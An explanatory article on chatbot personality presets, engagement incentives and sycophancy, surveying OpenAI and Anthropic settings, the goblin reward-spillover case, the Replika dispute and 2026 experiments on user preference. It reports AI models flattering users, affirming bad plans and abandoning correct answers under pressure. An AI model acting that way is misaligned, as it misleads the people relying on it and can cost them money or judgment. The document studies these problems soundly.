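# Engagement incentives and user preference for flattering chatbot personas

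## How chatbots came to offer a choice of personality

A chatbot persona is the consistent character and manner of a chatbot's answers, which may be formal or chatty, gentle or blunt, brief or expansive. Every chatbot's makers have to choose a default persona, which users get if they don't pick one themselves. For years, most users of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, used the default. Since August 2025, they have also been able to choose from a menu of ready-made personas, called personality presets.

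OpenAI developed ChatGPT's personality menu amid complaints from two sides. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after accepting, as The Independent reported, that an "overly flattering" tone could endanger some users. In August there was an outcry that the model's successor, GPT-5, was less friendly. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) gives that outcry as the likely reason for later additions to the menu. Letting each user choose looks like a way to satisfy both groups, but it also lets people who enjoy flattery choose settings that move towards it, and OpenAI would like those people to keep using ChatGPT.

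### Sycophancy, flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the evidence warrants. Flattery, one form of sycophancy, is unearned praise of the user or the user's work. Warmth is a friendly, caring manner, with or without agreement.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A user wants to put $60,000 of savings into a café and asks whether to sign the lease. By the user's own figures, the café needs 300 customers a day to break even, and about 200 people walk past each day. Here are four possible replies.

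| | Candid | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | "No. You need 300 customers a day and 200 people pass the door. Do not sign." | "Yes. A target of 300 customers a day is achievable at that location. Sign the lease." |
| Warm | "I can tell how much this café means to you, so I want to be straight about the numbers. You need 300 customers a day and only 200 people pass the door. Please hold off, and let's look for a busier street." | "What a lovely idea! You have a real instinct for this, and people will feel it as soon as they walk in. Sign the lease and don't look back." |

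Both candid replies give the same warning, and a user who took either seriously would keep the money. The warm sycophantic reply adds flattery (the "real instinct") to bad advice. The cold sycophantic reply gives equally bad advice without praise, and a reader watching for flattery would probably accept it. If the user had counted 3,000 passers-by, that evidence might have made "sign the lease" sound advice in any tone, and the user would have earned a compliment on the careful count.

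According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company made GPT-5's default persona warmer on 15 August 2025 by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". It distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests. That definition is narrower than the one above because it excludes cold sycophantic replies, which contain no flattery, and arguably also praise that the user takes as sincere. Telling the café's would-be owner "Great start" is warmth in OpenAI's sense, but it is flattery if the start is poor.

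### What happens when a user picks a preset

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of any text it receives. OpenAI places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and the user does not normally see them. A personality preset adds instructions about the chatbot's manner. The underlying model stays the same, so a user can switch between personas in seconds.

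OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of one such prompt, for the "Nerdy" preset. The prompt began by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". It then called for enthusiasm about knowledge and critical thinking, and for playful language to undercut pretension.

A few lines like these can change how an answer sounds quite a bit. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 just got 4 new personalities* put the question "Why is the sky blue?" to the four presets of August 2025. All four correctly explained that air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones. "Robot" did so in three dry sentences, while "Cynic" added a jibe about Mother Nature messing with us. "Listener" opened with "That's such a great question!", which is excessive praise for such a familiar question and so counts as very mild flattery by the definitions above.

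Presets shape how ChatGPT talks to the user, but OpenAI says they do not change its capabilities or safety rules. When a user asks for an email, a résumé or code, ChatGPT writes it in the tone the request calls for, whichever preset is on.

Users can also shape ChatGPT's replies through custom instructions and memory, either of which can override a preset. Custom instructions are the user's standing requests about tone, level of detail and areas of focus, as OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) explains. In July 2026 OpenAI raised their limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, enough to describe a persona at some length. Memory keeps details from earlier conversations, and an upgrade that OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 makes it update automatically. The US technology columnist Kim Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, warns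 that an old instruction to "be encouraging" can weaken the bluntest preset, and suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers about how the user likes to be spoken to. A user can therefore end up with a flattering persona without changing the preset and perhaps, through memory, without deliberately asking for one.

Training works at a deeper level than any of these because it changes the model itself, whereas a preset only changes the text that the model receives. In reinforcement learning, the most important training method here, a model produces many answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

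In practice companies do both, and training for a personality can also change answers given without its prompt. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style, to make them better at following the Nerdy prompt. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI's staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, they found that the Nerdy reward favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the prompt. The company thinks that later rounds of training on the model's own output reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy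 preset, mentioned goblins even more often.

Goblins are harmless, but the mechanism is not specific to them. If a company rewarded an encouraging style for one preset, some of that style could turn up in answers to people who never chose that preset. The investigation did not look at praise.

### The ChatGPT menu from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released the first four personalities with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, alongside a Default it described as clear, neutral and adaptable. Listener was the warm one, meant to reflect the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit". With GPT-5.1, on 12 November 2025, OpenAI renamed the original four and added three, bringing the total to eight options including Default (SD Times, *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*).

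| August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Default |
| Listener | Friendly | Friendly |
| Robot | Efficient | Efficient |
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical |
| Nerd | Nerdy | (withdrawn in March) |
| | Professional | Professional |
| | Candid | Candid |
| | Quirky | Quirky |

OpenAI gave two reasons for this design. It said the options matched what it had learned about how people already steered the model. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo also cited company research in which many people preferred simple, guided control to many settings, though Simo conceded that eight personalities could not cover human diversity. For those who wanted finer control, Simo pointed to improved custom instructions. ChatGPT might also offer to change a user's settings when the user showed a preference for a certain tone in conversation.

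On 19 December 2025 OpenAI added controls for four "characteristics": warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each has three settings (more, default and less) and works on top of the chosen preset. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with a request for job interview tips. The sample reply begins "You've got this" with warmth turned up, and with a plain list of what preparation should include when warmth is turned down.

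The low settings do not remove every kind word. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, Graham Barlow tested the controls by telling ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away. With the base style set to Professional and both warmth and enthusiasm turned down, the reply still described being organised as "a small victory worth enjoying". A single reply is very weak evidence, but it suggests that "less" means only less than the user's previous setting.

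In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default persona to make it more conversational. The default persona, too, depends partly on written instructions. On 17 March, OpenAI withdrew Nerdy and moved its users to the default. In late October, the menu offered Default plus six styles, with the four characteristics underneath.

No preset on that menu is labelled "flattering" or anything similar. The closest is Friendly, which OpenAI describes as giving replies that bring out trade-offs and likely outcomes. OpenAI's sample answers fit the description. When a user asks whether it is overthinking to worry about a message read an hour ago, the Friendly sample starts with "Probably" and then adds that this is no moral failing, which puts it in the warm and candid cell of the café table. The Candid preset combines blunt feedback with encouragement and is meant for moments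 when sugarcoating would get in the way. However, OpenAI picked these samples to advertise its own presets, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of what users get.

The point about the missing label also leaves out the default personality. Komando, a columnist, reports that when a user asks whether a plan is any good, ChatGPT's default answer opens with a compliment, which makes people read the rest more kindly than they should. Komando gives no count to support this, but the observation still matters because the default probably reaches far more people than any preset. Komando thinks that most users have never opened the settings. OpenAI's figure of 2.5% of responses for Nerdy is consistent with that, though it covers only one preset.

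### Other companies' assistants

Anthropic, by contrast, gave its chatbot Claude presets that were ways of presenting information more than characters. Its announcement, *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*, introduced three of these "styles", Formal, Concise and Explanatory, none of which is a warm companion. Users could also upload a writing sample and have Claude generate a style from it. Anthropic distinguished styles, which govern how Claude delivers a response, from profile and project instructions, which supply context and guidance.

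According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is now removing the Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles from that menu, keeping Learning, and converting users' own styles into "skills", which stay off until the user turns them on. Claude Code, its tool for programmers, still has built-in styles. Anthropic's *Output styles* lists these as Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning, and again none is labelled as flattering.

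Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and several other assistants also let users adapt their replies, according to *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a guide from the Spanish news site El Plural. Some have lasting settings, while others respond better to written instructions, projects or a carefully worded request. Where users have to write the instruction themselves, the company offers no list of personas to inspect for a flattering one, and whether the chatbot flatters depends on what the user asks for and how the company trained the model.

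### Engagement, A/B tests and feedback signals

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by the share who return the next day. Companies that depend on subscriptions or advertising have an interest in increasing it. They compare versions of a product with A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users and measure how each group behaves. OpenAI's release notes mention adjustments of this kind. In early 2026 the company twice shortened the time that one of its models spent thinking by default, first because it had observed that users preferred faster responses and then because of further testing. A company can test a warmer greeting in the same way. Companies also collect feedback signals, which are data on what users liked, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. They use these to train the model itself, whereas A/B tests help staff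 choose between finished versions.

Both methods can favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. Suppose that the café's would-be owner clicks thumbs-up on the warm sycophantic reply, comes back the next day, and a year later loses the $60,000. The company has data on the click and the return visit within a day, but most likely never has data on the loss. If enough users behaved like this one, a company that simply followed its data would drift towards the harmful reply. It would drift away from that reply if enough users preferred the warning, or left when they noticed that they were being humoured.

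The central question about personality menus is whether flattering personas become more common over time, even if nobody intends it, because users can choose a persona and companies want to keep those users. If they do, the next questions are how flattery harms the people who choose it and whether anyone is entitled to limit that choice for their own good.

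## Three views on offering flattering personas

Few people in this debate explicitly defend flattery. The disagreement is over how far a company should go to prevent it when users seem to want it. Some would let adult users decide. Others want developers to limit sycophancy in the model itself, so that users can't restore it by choosing a different persona. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a position between these two, in which users can choose how the chatbot talks but the company decides how honest it has to be.

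### The Replika dispute

OpenAI's staff argued over an early form of this question in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Outside developers could already build products on the company's language model, including Replika, an app in which people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with these companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

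In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the argument that followed, drawing on their interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the model. Others answered, in memos and on the company's Slack, that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

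That dispute was more about companionship and emotional manipulation than praise, but both sides' arguments came back when ChatGPT got its personality menu. GPT-5, which had drawn complaints for being less friendly, also pushed back against delusional thinking. In mid-October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. Within a month, OpenAI released the enlarged menu, which included Friendly. It also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which would undo the ban from the Replika period.

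### Let users choose

The argument for leaving the choice to users needs four premises if it is to cover flattering personas as well as friendly ones.

1. People differ in what helps them, so any single persona will suit some users and fail others.
2. Adults are usually better placed than a company to know what they need.
3. Encouragement and validation do people good, sometimes even when the evidence does not warrant them.
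4. A company can protect the few people for whom a validating chatbot is dangerous without restricting everyone else.
5. A company should therefore offer agreeable personas alongside blunt ones and let adults pick.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that Sinan Aral's group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts the common assumption that sycophancy is always harmful. Raphaël Raux, a member of the group, compares choosing a chatbot's personality to choosing friends and says that AI is "not one size fits all". For instance, a new employee with little confidence might do better with more encouragement, while a seasoned manager might trust the tool more without the encouragement. Fidji Simo of OpenAI made a similar argument about human differences when defending the November 2025 menu.

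Raux and a colleague, Rui Zuo, are still testing the idea. They are measuring how sycophantic the leading models are, how far people's opinions move when a chatbot is more or less sycophantic, and whether people's decisions then get better or worse. Until they have results, the examples of the new employee and the manager are hypotheses. Even if both are confirmed, that would not show that users should choose the setting themselves. The researchers suspect that an unsure person may benefit from relying on a sycophantic chatbot, while a person who already relies on AI too much may not. The over-reliant person could easily want the agreeable setting more. And in the example of the new employee, someone else, presumably the employer, seems to turn up the encouragement.

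In 2020, OpenAI's employees defended Replika's users on a different basis, arguing that adults should be allowed to do what they want. This argument does not require adults to know best, because people can have a right to make choices that turn out badly for them. Someone who believes that can give up the second premise and keep the conclusion. OpenAI made a related argument in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026. It wrote that it valued human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that training models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society would mean ruling on morality at a very broad level. The passage concerns instructions in general, but an instruction to be encouraging is an easy case.

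OpenAI had also treated choice as a remedy for flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement explaining why it withdrew the April 2025 update, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. In the same sentence it promised more personalisation, to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaved. Offering more control makes sense if people disliked the update because they had not chosen the flattery, but less sense if many of them liked it.

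Altman's version of the argument depends heavily on protecting a minority, because the October post justified looser rules by saying that the worst problems were under control. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. They found signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people on the same basis. The safeguards OpenAI described at the time were mostly for young people and people in distress: better recognition of users in crisis, searches for talk of suicide, alerts to parents, and a stricter model for teenagers.

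Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. The two sets of figures are compatible, because OpenAI counted people who already showed signs in their chats, while the professionals were describing people who might develop them. A company could plausibly make special arrangements for fewer than one user in a thousand, but the case for a free choice with a few exceptions looks much weaker if closer to one in ten need them.

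### Users' testimony about validation

The claim that validation does people good rests mainly on what users say about it. The largest collection of their accounts comes from Reddit. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that some 54,000 people wrote on r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concerns about it.

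That near-tie is weak evidence of how users in general feel. The researchers counted words from prepared lists. They concede that this method gives only estimates, and it is unreliable with sarcasm. People who post on a forum about ChatGPT are not typical of its users, and the study period included the weeks when admirers of GPT-4o were protesting its replacement. The comments are more useful for showing the reasons people gave for their views.

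One commenter, who worked in mental health, admired GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support took courage. Another linked its manner to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that therapists should show clients "unconditional positive regard". Other users credited its validation with helping them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or manage autistic meltdowns, and some thought it had saved their lives. The people who valued it most tended to be dealing with trauma or low self-esteem, or to have few others to turn to.

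Much of this testimony supports warmth. Telling a severely depressed person that it took courage to ask for help is kind and very probably true, so it is not sycophancy in the sense used here. A strictly honest chatbot could say it. The user-choice argument depends on cases in which unwarranted agreement or praise helped someone, and the Reddit comments seldom give enough detail to tell whether that happened.

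The critical comments are easier to classify. A person with health anxiety asked for statistics about illnesses, received them without question and became more worried. The founder of a start-up tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Another user had been sure that a project would succeed, but lost all motivation and gave it up after learning how readily ChatGPT pleases people. An estimated 1.4% of the discussions included concerns about addiction, and 1.3% included complaints that constant agreement had made the chatbot's feedback hard to trust.

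About 8% of the discussions were about custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This is some of the better evidence for leaving the choice to users, because these users noticed the problem and acted on it. Some were satisfied with the results, others thought the available settings made the chatbot less intelligent, and a few stopped using AI for anything emotional.

For TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Becca Caddy interviewed several people who enjoy the praise (names changed). "Claire" found ChatGPT "sycophantic to the point of being untrustworthy" and rolled her eyes at its approval, but still liked it. "Luca", whose employer undervalued him, knew that the chatbot was only repeating his own view back to him and found this oddly therapeutic. Both got something from sycophancy while recognizing it as sycophancy. "Nadia", who revised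 for a master's exam with Claude three weeks after her father's death, described something more like ordinary kindness combined with useful help.

Everyone Caddy spoke to who had leaned heavily on AI in a difficult period eventually came to find its validation insincere. Luca began to wonder whether he was being "love bombed" and toned down the personality settings, which is how a menu of personas is supposed to work. "Abbey" had been using ChatGPT to deal with a difficult manager, and its support had made her feel seen. Then she pasted in a conversation and the chatbot mistakenly took the manager's side. She realised only then that it would have agreed with her even when she was wrong. People evidently can learn what an agreeable chatbot is doing, but Abbey learned by accident, after the advice had already mattered to her. Caddy also looked for people who had enjoyed the encouragement and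 spoke to only a handful, so the interviews can't show how many others never come to doubt it.

Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. They recommend that a chatbot show new users how to change its settings and ask about their preferences during the first weeks, since people often cannot say what they want until they have tried it. They add that sycophancy might have a therapeutic use for vulnerable people under professional supervision. A preset that anyone can switch on lacks that supervision, so this point supports the user-choice view less than it first seems to.

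### Limit sycophancy in the model

Other researchers accept that people like agreeable chatbots and regard this as the difficulty.

1. When people can compare styles, most choose the one that agrees with them, and they choose it for how it makes them feel.
2. Its agreement can harm them and their relationships in ways that they do not notice at the time.
3. Companies gain from that choice, because people come back to a chatbot that agrees with them.
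4. Neither users nor companies following users' preferences will therefore correct the problem, and developers have to limit sycophancy in the model, whichever persona is on.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) draw nearly this conclusion from five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one, 54.6% of participants who had tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot wanted to continue with the agreeing one, most often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. In another, using an agreeing chatbot for three weeks left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than using a neutral one. The researchers infer that personality and style options alone are "unlikely to be sufficient", and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the model.

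The premise about companies comes from a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and their co-authors (2025), released as a preprint and later published in *Science*. It found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) quotes the concern about incentives: "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." In the same report, Ahmed, a University of Toronto researcher, calls the harm slow and invisible because people who hear constant validation stop questioning their own decisions.

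Writers on technology policy have reached similar conclusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April 2025 update argues that OpenAI's training had come to reward answers that pleased the customer immediately over answers that helped. *How a world of companion bots could erode our conscience* says that telling a chatbot not to flatter you is worthwhile, but that the work "can't be left to users alone" and builders should answer for the incentives they set. Krueger, looking back on the Replika period, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had been risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it monitors whether users return, since this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

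The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues bear directly on Altman's case for loosening the rules. The researchers found that the effects were not concentrated in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. If the harm is small for each person but spread across ordinary users, finding and protecting a vulnerable minority would leave most of it in place. Someone who favours user choice can reply that adults routinely accept small, widely shared harms for things they enjoy.

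How the researchers built their chatbots also helps explain why they look to the model for a solution. All the versions ran on GPT-4o. A system prompt, the same kind of instruction that makes a preset, was enough to produce the sycophantic version. For the neutral version, instructions that didn't mention agreement still left some validating language in the answers, and the researchers needed an extra step to remove it. If other models lean the same way, every preset on a menu starts from a model that already tends to agree, and a user who picks a neutral-sounding option may get more agreement than the name suggests.

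This evidence has several limits. Nearly half of the participants did not choose the agreeing chatbot. Those who did had exchanged only three messages with each version and knew them only as Models A, B and C, while a menu would describe its options. Ibrahim and colleagues say that future work should test whether labels, prompts to reflect or warnings about consequences would change people's preferences. If they did, better menus might achieve some of what these researchers want from training. All three chatbots also had the same instructions about tone, so the findings concern agreement and give no reason to remove a warm persona from the menu.

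The word "alone" also limits their conclusion. They ask companies to stop relying on personality options as protection, but not to withdraw them. A company could follow this advice and keep all its presets, as long as none could make the model endorse what it would otherwise question.

### Free manner, fixed honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed themselves on paper to roughly that arrangement.

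1. The manner of an answer is a matter of taste, and users should be able to set it.
2. What the chatbot presents as true, and how sure it claims to be, should not depend on the manner chosen.
3. The manner can change without changing the substance.
4. A company should not train a chatbot to chase momentary approval, and it should not train one to overrule users for their own good either.
5. Every persona should therefore meet the same standard of honesty, and once users have heard an honest answer, the decision is theirs.

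OpenAI states its position in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version already set a warm, empathetic and helpful default style that users could adapt. That version, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, also called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a model that hands out praise.

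In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI introduces the five values around which it reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Citing the list of changes, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style rules at the same time, so that style could follow users' preferences more closely.

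The fourth premise is close to OpenAI's own wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which the company rejects two kinds of model. One "optimizes for immediate approval" and so fails people in situations they did not foresee, where they most need help. The other privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. The model can raise these points, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI gives the example of a person about to send an angry email that they might regret on reflection.

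In the café example, this would let the would-be owner choose the friendliest persona available, but the chatbot would still have to warn that there were too few passers-by. If the owner understood the warning and wanted to go ahead, the chatbot would help with the letter to the landlord.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. In the January 2026 version, the company told Claude not to be sycophantic, flatter, or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. It wanted Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. It also asked Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and allowed users to ask for blunter feedback than the default. In Mowshowitz's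 view, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

Neither document can settle the matter until someone decides what counts as manner, which is already in dispute. OpenAI described its October deletions as retiring style guidance, but they included "kindness" and whole sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz objects that these were never merely matters of style. Praise is difficult to classify too. The MIT researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which covers flattery, reassurance and tone. This distinction treats flattery as part of how an answer is said. Yet "You have a real instinct for this" is a claim about the café owner, and the evidence does not support it. A company that classifies praise as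 manner will therefore permit flattery under its honesty standard.

Some principles in the Model Spec are "user-level", which Mowshowitz explains means that a user can override them with an explicit instruction. If a rule against flattery worked this way, it would protect people who never chose a flattering persona but not those who did. A position that requires honesty would then be hard to distinguish in practice from letting users choose. To be a real alternative, it needs at least some honesty rules that users can't override.

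Both companies also fall short of their own documents. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as KIberblick notes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic singled out both subjects as exceptions. Facts are scarce on these subjects and people care a great deal about the answers, so it is hard even to say what a fixed standard of honesty would require. The Model Spec may not help much here. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not show a model what to do in difficult cases.

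Ibrahim and colleagues raise a concern that would remain even if companies fully met the standard. They suspect that a chatbot with long-term memory of its user could make people feel effortlessly understood without overt sycophancy, and that this might affect their relationships in the same way. They have not tested this, because their chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. If they are right, the café owner's friendships could suffer even if the chatbot's honesty protected the owner's savings.

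Each view depends on a premise that supporters of the other two reject or at least doubt.

| View | Premise it needs | Who rejects or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Let users choose | Adults who pick an agreeable persona mostly know what they are getting, and companies can protect the few at serious risk separately. | Supporters of limits in the model think that people choose what feels good and that the harm reaches ordinary users. Supporters of fixed honesty accept a free choice of tone but not of what the chatbot presents as true. |
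| Limit sycophancy in the model | Users who can choose will not correct the problem themselves, and companies profit from leaving it alone. | Supporters of user choice point to people who notice the flattery and turn it down. Supporters of fixed honesty accept limits on substance but would leave the final decision to an informed user. |
| Free manner, fixed honesty | Manner can vary without affecting substance, and honest substance is protection enough. | Supporters of user choice say that some people benefit from praise they know to be unearned. Some supporters of limits in the model suspect that feeling effortlessly understood can do harm even when every statement is true. |

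## Whether people prefer flattering answers

Each of the three views depends partly on what users like. Four experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, a majority chose an agreeing chatbot over two less agreeable ones. In another, people liked a chatbot slightly less when researchers made it more sycophantic.

Much of the conflict between findings comes from researchers using different chatbots as the baseline. A chatbot can challenge its user, stay neutral, agree about as much as today's default chatbots do, or agree even more. Researchers who make a neutral chatbot more agreeable can learn whether people like agreement at all, while those who start with a default chatbot can learn whether people want more agreement than they already get. The second comparison matters more for a personality menu, since its users start from the default.

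All four experiments concern sycophancy as a whole. None of the researchers varied unearned praise while holding agreement fixed, so the results can't show whether people prefer flattery independently of agreement.

### From challenge to the default

In the last of their five experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 US adults to discuss a personal situation with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order. The agreeing chatbot was the favourite of 273 people (54.6%), compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. The researchers found no sign that the result depended on the topic, or that people favoured whichever chatbot they had tried first.

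People in this majority were more likely than others to feel understood by their chatbot, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

A choice of this kind shows how many people prefer something but not how strongly. Someone who could barely tell the chatbots apart counts as much as someone who found two of them unbearable. The neutral chatbot was also unusual because the model's usual validating language had been removed. The participants preferred agreement to its absence, but the experiment did not include an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot show whether they would have wanted more agreement than ChatGPT normally gives.

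In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using system prompts to define three of them. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, changing its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona looked for reasons the user might be right and raised any concerns very gently. The "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement ahead of accuracy and gave way when the user pushed back. The fourth, default persona had no persona instructions.

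Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to one persona each. Every participant discussed the same three proposals with their assigned persona: stronger moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants used five-point scales to rate how respectful and trustworthy the chatbot was and how satisfied they were. The researchers also ran standard tests on the personas without human participants. One measured how often a persona validated people who described social situations. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the persona's answers to factual questions and argued for a wrong answer.

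| Persona | Validated the user | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 81.9% | | |
| Default | 78.4% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective persona came last on both ratings, and people trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. They did not exactly dislike it, since they gave it an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect. But they rated the default clearly higher, even though it was much easier to talk out of a correct answer. On ordinary questions without pushback, all four personas scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the prompts changed how readily the model gave in but had little effect on its knowledge.

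Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap, a name that is easy to read too much into. The participants never saw the factual tests. They discussed proposals on which reasonable people disagree, so the chatbot had no correct answer to abandon. The researchers say the ratings can't show whether people would still prefer the more yielding chatbot after watching it get something wrong.

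The prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have objected to how the objective persona disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. The objective persona may also have unsettled them. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% of those with the default, but the differences among the four personas on this measure fell just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. People changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, in roughly 37% of discussions.

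Participants talked about as long with the objective persona as with the hard-sycophantic one. Conversations averaged 3.57 and 3.28 exchanges respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The study required a certain number of exchanges, which may have hidden some reluctance to continue. Still, a company that measured only the length of these chats would have found no reason to prefer the sycophantic persona.

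In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using a persona's feedback. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. An AI grader scored the quality of the final emails from 0 to 5, and the scores did not differ detectably, so participants had no visible benefit to weigh against the objective persona's less agreeable manner. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task may have been too easy for candid feedback to make much difference.

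Hall and Hart found a similar preference in an experiment on relationship problems, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean-language article on a blog that discloses its use of AI in writing, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

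The people whose chatbot validated them felt more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt that they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. Lee points out that feeling you have learned something and writing more about it are not the same as making a better decision. But the reactions show that how much people like a chatbot can differ from how instructive they find it, even within a single conversation.

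### More agreement than the default

According to Lee, people found Hall and Hart's default chatbot about as attractive and enjoyable as the validating one, and it prompted about as little extra thinking. People who wanted validation about a relationship could apparently get it from the default chatbot without asking.

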